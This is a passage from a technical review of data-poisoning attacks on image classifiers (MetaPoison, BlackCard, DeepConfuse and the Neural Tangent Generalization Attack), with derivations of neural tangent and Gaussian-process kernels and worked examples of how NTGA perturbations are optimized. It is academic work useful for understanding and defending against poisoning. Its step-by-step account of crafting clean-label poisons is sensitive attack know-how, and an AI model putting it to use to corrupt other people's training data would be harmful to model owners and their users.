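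*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) works on victims that train from scratch. It returns to the bilevel problem but unrolls only two training steps at a time. The attacker does this on 24 networks at different stages of training, averages the results, and restarts each network from new random weights once it has trained for long enough. Averaging is essential because poisons made on one network overfit to its weights and were ineffective on others. Restarting helped less, raising success from 51% to 60% in one test.

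With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, success rates ranged from 40% to 90% depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Poisons computed on ResNet-20 transferred to the other architectures more than 70% of the time. Huang, Geiping and colleagues then uploaded poisoned data to Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trains classifiers without revealing the architecture or the training procedure. They trained 20 models, two for each of ten target pictures of birds. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded, and accuracy on other pictures barely changed. The sample is small, but the victim was unknown in every respect that the review's definition mentions. The attacker did, however, have the complete training set and the exact picture to misclassify.

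*Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Guo and Liu, 2020) assumes a less informed attacker, who knows only the task and the names of the classes and has no access to the victim's training data. In its attack, BlackCard, the attacker downloads a pretrained network for the same task and trains a copy to put the target picture in the chosen class. The attacker then alters an ordinary picture of that class, say a dog, so that it still looks like a dog to a person but its features move away from the dog's and towards the target's. The retrained copy must also classify the result as a dog with near certainty. A victim's network trained on this picture learns to associate the target's features with dogs.

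One poisoned image succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials on five of the six datasets, and in 10.4% on CIFAR-10. With several poisoned images, success reached 100% on all six. These rates are much higher than those of Convex Polytope or MetaPoison, and the choice of target probably explains most of the difference. The target in the main experiments was a plain black card, which belongs to none of the classes, so the training set has no correctly labelled examples of it. A frog that an attacker wants classified as a ship is harder to misclassify because it resembles thousands of correctly labelled frogs in the training set. Guo and Liu show successful attacks with other targets, including a speed limit sign, but give no comparable success rates for them.

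BlackCard also depends on the victim being about as good as the surrogate, or better. On handwritten digits, a surrogate with 83.24% accuracy produced poison that made a victim with 98.21% accuracy misclassify the card with 100% confidence. With the accuracies reversed, the confidence was 6.43%. Guo and Liu argue that people normally deploy the best model available, so an attacker can pick a mediocre surrogate. This is plausible, but the attacker still has to assume something about the victim.

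Both BlackCard and Convex Polytope were designed for victim models the attacker cannot see. Clean-label, black-box poisoning therefore existed before 2021, and NTGA's claim to be first can hold only for its goal.

### Earlier and rival availability attacks

The Poisonous Label Attack (Liu, Li and Li, 2021) is also black-box and has the same goal as NTGA. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real ones. Hapuarachchi and Xiong set it apart only because it uses false labels. False labels make an attack easier to construct, and they have the same meaning for every victim network. If many cats are labeled "dog", any network that fits the data will learn some of the error, whatever its architecture.

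The noise generator DeepConfuse is harder to dismiss because it leaves the labels unchanged and is designed to lower accuracy on all clean test data. *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) tested it on CIFAR-10 with a noise budget of 0.032, roughly 8/255, and test accuracy fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. On handwritten digits, with a much larger budget of 0.3, accuracy fell from 99.32% to 0.25%. Guessing would have scored about 10% on the digits, so the network had learned systematically wrong answers.

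These victims had the same architecture as the network that helped to make the noise, but Feng and colleagues also tested other models. On digits they tried larger and smaller networks, as well as two models that aren't neural networks, a random forest and a support vector machine. On photographs they tried several versions of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. They report that the noise transferred well in all these tests. Yuan and Wu's experiments partly support this. When they made DeepConfuse noise on a convolutional network and trained a fully connected one on the altered digits, the second network's accuracy dropped from 96.26% to 15.48%.

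Yuan and Wu nevertheless class DeepConfuse as white-box, because nothing in its design handles unknown weights. This is debatable, since the noise is not fitted to a single set of weights. In the published algorithm, training runs for 500 trials, and the classifier starts each one from fresh random weights while the noise generator keeps what it has learned. MetaPoison restarts its networks similarly, and its inventors say they do so to make the poisons work on new ones. Feng and colleagues give no such reason for DeepConfuse, and their classifier has the same architecture in every trial. But NTGA also starts from an architecture, such as a five-layer fully connected network, and assumes its width is infinite.

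Whether NTGA came first depends on whether "black-box" describes how an attack is tested or how it is designed. If it describes the test, DeepConfuse was a clean-label, black-box availability attack two years earlier. (Hapuarachchi and Xiong date NTGA to 2018, which would put it before DeepConfuse, but Yuan and Wu published it in 2021.) If it describes the design, NTGA has a better claim, because Yuan and Wu chose its surrogate specifically to represent networks they did not know. But this second reading makes the label depend on the inventors' intent, while a data owner cares only whether the altered pictures protect against an unknown network.

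### Which combination is rare

The attacks differ at least as much in what they require of the data as in what they require of the model.

| Attack | Goal | Labels | Data altered or added | What the attacker needs besides a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-trigger backdoor | Backdoor | Usually false | A small number of samples | Control of some labels and of the test input |
| Convex Polytope | Targeted | Correct | 1% of the fine-tuning set | Similar training data and the target picture |
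| MetaPoison on AutoML | Targeted | Correct | 0.5% | The training set and the target picture |
| BlackCard | Targeted | Correct | One or a few pictures | The task, the class names and the target picture |
| DeepConfuse | Availability | Correct | Up to 100% | The training set |
| NTGA | Availability | Correct | 100% by default | The training set |

The fixed-trigger backdoor needs no surrogate. DeepConfuse and NTGA have their largest effects when they alter every training picture. Feng and colleagues defend this as realistic for an organization that has to release data for peer review but does not want the recipients to build a good model from it. Yuan and Wu also assume that the attacker owns the data. Neither attack suits someone who can add only a few pictures to another person's dataset.

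An availability attack is harder than the others because it has to change the victim's answers on many different clean inputs that the attacker never touches. A backdoor attacker can add the trigger to the input, and a targeted attacker needs only one wrong answer. Huang, Geiping and colleagues tested MetaPoison on progressively broader goals. It had double-digit success rates when targeting five pictures at once, but when the goal was to cause errors on everything, the error rate rose by only a few percentage points. They suggest that a loss covering a whole set of held-out pictures puts too many constraints on the poisons.

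Correct labels make black-box poisoning harder still. Most of what a network learns from a correctly labelled picture of a cat is true, so the attacker has to hide something in the pixels that the network will learn instead. A small perturbation budget limits what the attacker can hide. With no limit, the attacker could replace each picture with noise and keep the label, which would make the pictures useless to any network and to any human viewer. Within a budget of 8/255, the attacker has to use changes to which the network is unusually sensitive, and these differ between networks. Not knowing the victim network therefore hinders the attacker most when the budget is small.

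Other methods become available if any one of these constraints is relaxed. An attacker who can use false labels can try label flipping or the Poisonous Label Attack, one with a narrower goal can use backdoors or BlackCard, and one who knows the victim network can use attacks that differentiate through its training. Few attacks lower accuracy on all clean data, with correct labels and barely visible changes, when the network's design is unknown. Even these normally require the attacker to control most of the training set.

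## How wide neural networks reduce to Gaussian processes and kernels

Yuan and Wu's surrogate is based on results from the theory of deep learning. As a network's layers contain more and more units, the outputs of the untrained network approach a Gaussian process, a kind of random function, and training approaches a calculation with a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs.

### Kernels and Gaussian processes

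A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that gives a number for how similar two inputs are. A kernel method, as *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) defines it, predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the $N$ training inputs:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,k(x,x_i).$$

Training consists of choosing the coefficients $c_i$ so that $f$ fits the labels. Write $k(X,X)$ for the $N\times N$ table of similarities among the training inputs, and $k(x,X)$ for the row of similarities between a new input $x$ and each of them. An exact fit means solving $N$ linear equations, and the solution gives

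$$f(x)=k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}\,Y.$$

For two classes, the labels in $Y$ can be $1$ and $-1$, and the sign of $f(x)$ gives the predicted class. With ten classes, $Y$ has ten columns, and the predicted class is the one with the largest output.

The same formula also comes out of probability theory. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in several dimensions. Such a distribution depends only on the average of each value and on the covariance of each pair, which measures how far two values rise and fall together. Suppose that the averages are zero and that $k(x,x')$ is the covariance of $f(x)$ and $f(x')$. Someone who then learns that the function takes the values $Y$ at the inputs $X$ can narrow down its value at $x$. That value is still Gaussian, with

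$$\text{mean}\;\; k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}Y,\qquad \text{variance}\;\; k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}k(X,x).$$

The distribution before seeing the labels is called the prior, and the distribution after seeing them is called the posterior. The posterior mean is the kernel prediction described earlier. The posterior variance measures the remaining uncertainty, which is zero at the training inputs and larger for inputs unlike any of them.

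### Why a random network is a Gaussian process

Take a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units and a single output:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x).$$

Unit $j$ multiplies the input by its weights $w_j$ and applies a fixed activation function $\phi$, commonly the ReLU, $\phi(u)=\max(0,u)$. The output weights $a_j$ combine the units' outputs. Before training, all the weights are independent random draws, here from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

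For a fixed input, the output is a sum of $n$ independent random terms with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, such a sum approaches a Gaussian as $n$ grows, and the factor $1/\sqrt n$ keeps its variance from growing too. The theorem also covers the outputs for several inputs taken together, so they become jointly Gaussian, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. Radford Neal made this argument in the mid-1990s. The covariance is

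$$\Sigma(x,x')=\mathbb E_w\big[\phi(w\cdot x)\,\phi(w\cdot x')\big],$$

where $\mathbb E_w$ is the average over random weights. This is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel for one hidden layer. It contains no particular weights, since the formula averages over them.

Deeper networks need another step, because units in the second hidden layer share their inputs and are therefore not independent at finite width. In the limit they are jointly Gaussian with zero covariance, and Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the argument can start again at the next layer. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, obtain the kernel of each layer from that of the layer before:

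$$\Sigma^{(l+1)}(x,x')=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(v)\big]+\sigma_b^2.$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are Gaussian with mean zero, variances $\Sigma^{(l)}(x,x)$ and $\Sigma^{(l)}(x',x')$ and covariance $\Sigma^{(l)}(x,x')$. The constant $\sigma_w^2$ sets the initial variance of the weights, and $\sigma_b^2$ sets that of the biases, which each unit adds to its input.

This derivation makes the layers infinitely wide one after another, but in a real network they are all finite. A finite layer passes on inputs that are only approximately Gaussian, and the errors could in principle affect the next layer's limit. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Matthews, Rowland and colleagues proved that the limit still holds when the layers grow together, possibly at different rates. Their proof requires that the activation function grow at most linearly, which is true of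 the ReLU and most others in use. They also compared finite Bayesian networks with the matching Gaussian process on six small datasets and found close agreement on five. In *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019), Greg Yang extended the limit to a much wider range of architectures, including convolutional networks.

### From gradient descent to the tangent kernel

The NNGP kernel describes a network before gradient descent has changed it. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that another kernel describes the training. The derivation starts by replacing the network with a linear approximation around its initial weights $\theta_0$:

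$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The approximation is linear in the weights but not in the input $x$, so it can still represent curved decision boundaries. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two of these gradients,

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

The neural tangent kernel $K(x,x')$ measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the prediction at $x$. If the same weights affect both outputs in the same way, $K(x,x')$ is large, and training on $x'$ changes the prediction at $x$ almost as much as the prediction at $x'$.

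Suppose that the loss is half the sum of squared errors on the training set, and that the training steps are infinitely small, so that time $t$ is continuous. This idealized version of gradient descent is gradient flow. With learning rate $\eta$, the weights change at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_t}{dt}=-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_0).$$

Multiplying both sides by the gradient at $x$ turns this into an equation for the prediction itself:

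$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=-\eta\,K(x,X)\,\big(f_t(X)-Y\big).$$

The weights have dropped out. Since $K$ is constant, this is a linear differential equation, and on the training inputs its solution is

$$f_t(X)-Y=e^{-\eta Kt}\,\big(f_0(X)-Y\big),$$

where $K$ without arguments is the training matrix $K(X,X)$. The matrix exponential shrinks the error along each eigenvector of $K$ separately, by a factor $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ for eigenvalue $\lambda$. Putting this solution back into the equation for $x$ and integrating gives

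$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)\,K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta Kt}\big)\big(Y-f_0(X)\big).$$

In an infinitely wide network, $K$ is the same for every random initialization, while the initial outputs $f_0$ average to zero. The mean prediction over all initializations is therefore

$$\mu_t(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta K(X,X)t}\big)\,Y.$$

As $t$ grows, the exponential vanishes and the formula becomes ordinary kernel prediction. The formula gives the result of training as a function of the training inputs, labels, learning rate and training time, and the NTGA changes the training inputs to make this result worse.

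Training time matters because some patterns take far longer to learn than others. Jacot and colleagues used a network of width 10,000 to approximate the infinite-width limit and computed the kernel's three largest eigenvalues on 512 MNIST digits as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. With a learning rate of 1 and the loss averaged over the digits, the error along these eigenvectors halves roughly every 15, 640 and 890 steps. After 100 steps, a network has learned most of the first pattern, which is nearly a constant, but little of the others.

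### Why the approximation can be accurate

A linear approximation is normally good only near its starting point, but training has to change the outputs a lot. A wide network can do this while each weight stays close to its initial value. With the $1/\sqrt n$ scaling, the output's derivative with respect to a single weight is about $1/\sqrt n$, so each weight moves by about $1/\sqrt n$ during training, which is too little to change how any one hidden unit behaves. Each movement shifts the output by about $1/\sqrt n\times1/\sqrt n=1/n$, and $n$ such shifts in a consistent direction add up to a change that does not shrink with width.

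The kernel similarly becomes predictable as $n$ grows, because it is an average over $n$ random units and so approaches a fixed value by the law of large numbers. Jacot and colleagues proved that the NTK approaches a fixed kernel at initialization and stays there during training. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved that the gap between a network's predictions and those of its linear version stays of order $1/\sqrt n$ throughout training. In their experiments, a wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer closely followed its linear version on the full CIFAR-10 dataset.

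These results depend on several conditions:

- The closed-form solution requires squared loss. Classifiers more often train with cross-entropy, for which the differential equation has no such solution and needs a numerical solver.
- The learning rate must be small, below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$ in the proof by Lee, Xiao and colleagues, where the two $\lambda$s are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $K(X,X)$.
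- $K(X,X)$ must be invertible, which rules out duplicate training pictures.
- The width must grow while the dataset stays the same size. For a fixed width, the approximation gets worse as the dataset grows.
- The proofs of a constant kernel assume an activation function with a smooth slope, and the ReLU has a kink at zero. Jacot and colleagues doubt that this condition is strictly necessary, and both papers report good agreement in experiments with the ReLU.

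### A worked example

For the one-hidden-layer ReLU network above, the NTK is simple enough to calculate by hand. Let all inputs have length 1, so that two inputs differ only by the angle $\alpha$ between them. The derivatives of the output are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\phi(w_j\cdot x),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,a_j\,\mathbf 1[w_j\cdot x>0]\,x,$$

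where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the derivatives at $x$ by those at $x'$ and summing over all weights gives two averages over the $n$ units. Since $a_j^2$ averages to 1, they approach

$$K(x,x')=\mathbb E\big[\phi(w\cdot x)\,\phi(w\cdot x')\big]+(x\cdot x')\,P\big(w\cdot x>0\text{ and }w\cdot x'>0\big).$$

The expectation comes from training the output weights and is the NNGP kernel. The term with the probability comes from training the hidden weights.

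Only the part of $w$ in the plane of $x$ and $x'$ matters, and its direction there is equally likely to be any angle $\psi$. It has a positive product with $x$ on one half of the circle and with $x'$ on another half. The two halves overlap in a wedge of angle $\pi-\alpha$, so the probability is $(\pi-\alpha)/2\pi$. For the expectation, the squared length of $w$ in the plane averages 2, which gives

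$$\frac{2}{2\pi}\int_{\alpha-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\psi\,\cos(\psi-\alpha)\,d\psi=\frac{\sin\alpha+(\pi-\alpha)\cos\alpha}{2\pi}.$$

Since $x\cdot x'=\cos\alpha$, the kernel is

$$K(\alpha)=\frac{\sin\alpha+2(\pi-\alpha)\cos\alpha}{2\pi}.$$

| Angle | From the output weights (NNGP kernel) | From the hidden weights | NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.440 | 0.361 | 0.801 |
| 60° | 0.304 | 0.167 | 0.471 |
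| 90° | 0.159 | 0 | 0.159 |

Now train the network on two inputs at right angles, labelled $1$ and $-1$. The task is to predict a third input between them, 60° from the first and 30° from the second. The training matrix has 1 on its diagonal and 0.159 elsewhere. The label vector $(1,-1)$ happens to be an eigenvector of this matrix, with eigenvalue $1-0.159=0.841$, so the formula reduces to

$$\mu_t=\frac{0.471-0.801}{0.841}\big(1-e^{-0.841\,\eta t}\big)=-0.393\,\big(1-e^{-0.841\,\eta t}\big).$$

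The mean prediction is $-0.22$ at $\eta t=1$ and settles at $-0.393$, so on average the network assigns the new input to the class of the nearer training input. Rotating either training input changes the kernel values smoothly, so we can compute how the prediction responds by differentiating, without training a network or using its weights.

### Trained networks and the Bayesian posterior

The infinite-width limit leads to two distributions over predictions. One is the Bayesian posterior, obtained by conditioning a Gaussian process prior with the NNGP kernel on the labels. The other is the distribution of predictions across networks trained by gradient descent from random initial weights. Lee, Xiao and colleagues show that the two coincide if training changes only the last layer. If training changes all the layers, the predictions are still Gaussian, but their distribution is generally not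 the posterior of any probabilistic model. Jacot and colleagues note that after long training, the mean prediction equals the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with the NTK as its covariance. The variance differs from that posterior's variance because the covariance of the networks' initial outputs is the NNGP kernel, not the NTK.

In the worked example, the NNGP posterior has mean $-0.399$ and standard deviation 0.228, while the predictions of fully trained networks have mean $-0.393$ and standard deviation 0.229. The difference is easier to see in larger problems. Lee, Xiao and colleagues trained 100 networks of width 8,192 on 128 examples, and the predictions followed the gradient-descent formula closely but differed noticeably from the NNGP posterior.

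This line of poisoning research uses only the mean of the gradient-descent distribution. This suits a data owner who doesn't know the victim's initial weights, since the mean averages over all of them. However, the mean leaves out how much individual networks vary. For the third input, the outputs have a mean of $-0.393$ and a standard deviation of 0.229, so about 4% of infinitely wide networks would put it in the class opposite to the mean's prediction.

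Some query attacks also use a Gaussian process, but they fit it to the target model's scores and use its mean and variance to pick the next query. This Gaussian process models one particular system from its outputs, usually with a general-purpose kernel. The NTK is instead derived from a network's architecture, and the attacker applies it to training labels without querying the victim's model.

### Lazy training and feature learning

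Chizat, Oyallon and Bach called it lazy training when a model behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), they showed that nearly any model trains this way if its output starts close to zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant, so width is not the essential cause. With that scaling, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the labels.

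A lazy network does not learn features. Its kernel compares inputs through the gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, which depend on the random initial weights and not on the training data. Ordinary networks adapt their hidden layers to the task, for example by developing units that respond to fur or wheels. *Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) points out that the NNGP has the same limitation, because its kernel is fixed before the data arrive. Infinite width does not in itself prevent feature learning. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) takes the limit of the entire training procedure rather than of the network at initialization, and obtains infinitely wide networks that learn features. These networks have no fixed kernel, so the closed-form prediction no longer applies.

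Under standard training, the kernel changes substantially early on. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At various points they switched to a linear approximation around the current weights and trained only that. Within three or four passes through the data, the kernel outperformed the initial one by a factor of three. Linear versions taken 15% to 45% of the way through training did as well as the fully trained network. A kernel computed partway through training can therefore describe the rest of training well, but the kernel that an attacker could compute from random weights does not.

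### How large the gap is

Whether a finite network or its infinite-width kernel is more accurate depends heavily on the architecture. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on CIFAR-10. For fully connected networks, the kernels were more accurate, even when the finite networks used large learning rates and other common techniques. For convolutional networks with pooling, which average over all positions in the picture before the output, the finite networks were more accurate. The kernels reached their best test accuracies by averaging predictions over cropped and flipped copies of the training pictures.

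| Architecture behind the kernel | NTK | NNGP kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 61.5% | 62.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 70.5% | 73.2% |
| Convolutional with pooling | 83.7% | 84.8% |

For comparison, the cleanly trained ResNet-18 networks reached about 95% in the experiments on unlearnable data. The NNGP kernel was usually the better of the two kernels and needed about half the memory and computation, even though it corresponds to training only the last layer.

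Convolutional layers apply the same weights at every position, so shifting an image shifts the layer's output. Without pooling, this property has no effect on the predictions of an infinitely wide network. In a test by Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, a wide convolutional network without pooling was no more robust to shifted images than a fully connected one, while a narrower convolutional network trained with weight decay was much more robust. A convolutional kernel may therefore fail to reproduce a convolutional victim's robustness to shifts.

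The victim's training procedure can widen the gap. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found that large learning rates and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, stop even wide networks from matching the kernel. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, while regularized kernel prediction in effect keeps them near their initial values. Combining weight decay with early stopping raised the accuracy of convolutional networks without pooling by a further 10 to 15 points, making them more accurate than both kernels. A data owner has to expect the victim to use these methods, since they are ordinary training practices.

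Work from 2025 relates the gap to the amount of data. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) defines a "feature learning gap" for $m$ training examples,

$$\Delta(m)=\text{test error of the NTK's mean prediction}-\text{test error of the trained network}.$$

On CIFAR-10, the network and the kernel performed comparably up to about 10,000 training examples, a fifth of the full training set. On some artificial tasks, including ones where the answer depends on only a few combinations of the input values, the network clearly outperformed the kernel after about 1,000 examples. For a large class of such tasks, the number of examples needed grows much faster with problem size for a kernel than for a network, in some cases exponentially.

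*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that the last hidden layer moved significantly from its initial state even in ReLU networks with far more weights than they needed. It concludes that a strict division into lazy and feature-learning networks may be too simple, but it still recommends the NTK as a baseline. *Kernel Reboot* (2026) studies networks that represent signals such as images. It attributes the infinite-width kernel's sometimes poor performance to its fixed features and proposes a method that uses finite-width kernels instead. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) calls the fixed-kernel view powerful but says it "intentionally suppresses feature learning". Its own analysis evaluates a finite network's gradients at the trained weights.

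All these comparisons measure how well a kernel predicts clean data, but a surrogate that is less accurate than the victim can still be useful for poisoning if changes to the training data harm both in the same way. However, a poison that works by distorting similarities under the initial kernel could lose its effect once the victim has learned different features.

### Infinite-width and empirical kernels

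The infinite-width NTK of a fully connected network depends on the network's depth, activation function and initial weight variance, but not on the particular weights. The empirical NTK is the same inner product of gradients, computed in one finite network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it as a matrix that depends on the training points, the current weights and the way the network is parameterized. The empirical kernel differs between initializations and changes as the network trains.

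At initialization, a finite network's empirical kernel varies randomly around the infinite-width kernel. Jacot and colleagues drew ten random networks of width 500 and ten of width 10,000. The average kernel was very similar at both widths, but individual kernels varied more among the narrow networks. After 200 training steps, the kernels had visibly grown in the narrow networks and barely changed in the wide ones.

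In Lee, Xiao and colleagues' comparison, the kernel of a network of width $n$ initially differs from the infinite-width kernel by about $1/\sqrt n$, but training moves it by only about $1/n$ at the small learning rates the theory assumes. For $n=2{,}048$, these are roughly 2% and 0.05%, ignoring constant factors. A finite network's own initial kernel should therefore predict its training better than the infinite-width kernel does, and they observed this with a network of that width on 256 CIFAR-10 images. An attacker without the victim's initial weights cannot use this advantage.

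An attacker can also train a surrogate network and then compute its empirical kernel, as Hayase and Oh do for the backdoor attack NTBA. Unlike the infinite-width kernel, this kernel includes learned features, but they come from one network that the attacker chose. Transfer experiments are needed to test whether these features resemble the victim's.

Memory and computing time also affect the choice. Any kernel method compares every pair of training examples, so for the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10 the matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes 20 gigabytes at eight bytes each. The time to solve the equations grows with the cube of the number of examples. For a fully connected network, each entry of the infinite-width kernel comes from a short recursion like the one in the worked example. With pooling, each entry requires comparing every position in one picture with every position in the other,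 and Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues put the computing time for all of CIFAR-10 at around 1,200 GPU hours. The kernels of the most accurate architectures therefore also take the longest to compute, and an attacker improving a poison step by step has to recompute the kernel whenever the pictures change.

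## The Neural Tangent Generalization Attack

Yuan and Wu presented NTGA at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2021. They replaced the inner half of the bilevel problem with the kernel formula for very wide networks, so the attacker has a single function to maximize.

### From two problems to one

In the bilevel problem, the attacker needs the trained weights $\theta^*(\delta)$ only to work out the predictions for the validation pictures. The kernel formula gives those predictions directly, averaged over all random initial weights. Let $\hat K=K(X+\delta,X+\delta)$ hold the kernel values among the altered training pictures, and let $\hat K_v=K(X_v,X+\delta)$ hold those between each clean validation picture and each altered training picture. In this notation, Yuan and Wu solve

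$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal T}\;L\Big(\hat K_v\,\hat K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta\hat Kt}\big)Y,\;Y_v\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the surrogate's learning rate and $t$ is its training time. The attack is clean-label, so it leaves the labels $Y$ unchanged. The weights no longer appear, so the condition that they minimize the training loss is gone too. The formula is for a surrogate trained with squared loss, but the attacker can use another loss to measure the damage on the validation images.

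The gradient is now much easier to compute. Changing a pixel in training picture $j$ alters row $j$ and column $j$ of $\hat K$ and column $j$ of $\hat K_v$. These changes affect the matrix inverse and the exponential, then the predictions, and finally the loss. Each step is an explicit formula, so automatic differentiation can work back from the loss to the pixel without unrolling the training. The training time appears only in an exponent, so predicting the result of a million training steps takes no more computation than predicting that of ten.

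The attacker starts with some $\delta$ within the budget and improves it by projected gradient ascent. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute $\hat K$ and $\hat K_v$ for the current pictures, then the predictions and the validation loss.
2. Compute the gradient $G$ of that loss with respect to every entry of $\delta$.
3. Move every entry by a fixed amount $\alpha$, up where $G$ is positive and down where it is negative.
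4. Cut back any entry that has left the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\delta\leftarrow\text{clip}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\text{sign}(G),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\big).$$

Each round uses only the sign of $G$, so a pixel with little influence moves as far as one with a lot. The attacker loses nothing by this, because the budget limits each value separately, and moving one pixel less would not allow another to move more. The attack runs for ten rounds by default. On CIFAR-10, Yuan and Wu set $\alpha$ to 0.003, so ten rounds can move a value by up to 0.03, just under the budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

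They also tried a faster version with one round and $\alpha=\epsilon$, and report that it was about as strong. This holds for short training times. With a convolutional surrogate and $t=8$, one round lowered the accuracy of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 to 32.46%, and ten rounds to 33.29%. For longer training times, the extra rounds can make the attack much stronger. On MNIST with $t=512$, a fully connected network had 44.02% accuracy after the one-round attack but only 1.20% after ten rounds.

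### A worked example with two training points

Take two training inputs, $x_1$ with label $+1$ and $x_2$ with label $-1$. Suppose that the kernel of every input with itself is 1 and that $K(x_1,x_2)=0.2$. A validation input $x$ belongs to class $+1$ and has kernel values 0.7 with $x_1$ and 0.3 with $x_2$. The label vector $(1,-1)$ is an eigenvector of the training matrix with eigenvalue $1-0.2=0.8$, so the formula gives

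$$\mu_t(x)=\frac{0.7-0.3}{0.8}\big(1-e^{-0.8\,\eta t}\big)=0.5\,\big(1-e^{-0.8\,\eta t}\big).$$

The prediction is about 0.275 at $\eta t=1$ and 0.5 at convergence. Both are positive, so the surrogate classifies $x$ correctly.

Now suppose that the attacker alters both training inputs a little. Their kernel value with each other becomes 0.3, and their kernel values with $x$ become 0.45 and 0.5. The converged prediction is then

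$$\frac{0.45-0.5}{1-0.3}\approx-0.07,$$

and the surrogate puts $x$ in the wrong class. Half the squared error at $x$ rises from 0.125 to about 0.574. The labels have not changed, and the surrogate still fits them perfectly, with outputs of exactly $+1$ and $-1$ on the altered training inputs. A victim who looked only at training accuracy would therefore notice nothing. The same happened with a real network, a DenseNet121 that Yuan and Wu trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures. It reached about 100% accuracy on the training pictures and about 37% on the test pictures.

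The gradient shows how the attacker finds such a change. Write $a$ and $b$ for the kernel values of $x$ with $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $c$ for the kernel value between the two training inputs. The converged prediction is $\mu=(a-b)/(1-c)$, and at the starting values its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial a}=1.25,\qquad\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial b}=-1.25,\qquad\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial c}=\frac{a-b}{(1-c)^2}=0.625.$$

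The attacker can lower the prediction by making $x$ less similar to $x_1$ and more similar to $x_2$. Raising $c$ alone is counterproductive at first, since a change from 0.2 to 0.3 would raise the prediction from 0.5 to 0.57. But once $b$ is larger than $a$, the same change makes the wrong answer stronger, moving the prediction from about $-0.06$ to $-0.07$.

The attacker cannot set kernel values directly, only pixels, and a pixel in $x_1$ affects both $a$ and $c$. By the chain rule,

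$$\frac{d\mu}{dx_1}=1.25\,\frac{\partial K(x,x_1)}{\partial x_1}+0.625\,\frac{\partial K(x_1,x_2)}{\partial x_1}.$$

The second term depends on $x_2$, so the best change to one training input depends on the other. With thousands of training images, the best change to each depends on all the others.

### Choosing the training time

In the two-point example, the training time affects the size of the prediction but not its sign. With more training points it can also affect the sign. Let $\lambda_i$ and $u_i$ be the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of $\hat K$, and let $k_x$ be the row of kernel values between $x$ and the altered training inputs. The prediction is then a sum of contributions that grow at different speeds:

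$$\mu_t(x)=\sum_i p_i\,\big(1-e^{-\eta\lambda_it}\big),\qquad p_i=\frac{(k_xu_i)(u_i^\top Y)}{\lambda_i}.$$

Suppose that $x$ belongs to class $+1$ and only two contributions to the model's output matter, $+0.5$ with eigenvalue 1 and $-0.8$ with eigenvalue 0.001. A fully trained model outputs $-0.3$ and misclassifies $x$. But the positive contribution is almost complete by $\eta t=5$, while the negative one does not outweigh it until about $\eta t=980$. If training stops at $\eta t=100$, the model outputs about $+0.42$ and classifies $x$ correctly.

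Victims often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. In early stopping, they stop when the model's performance on held-out data no longer improves. An attacker who sets $t$ to infinity maximizes the loss of a fully trained model, and much of the damage may come from patterns the victim's model never trains long enough to learn.

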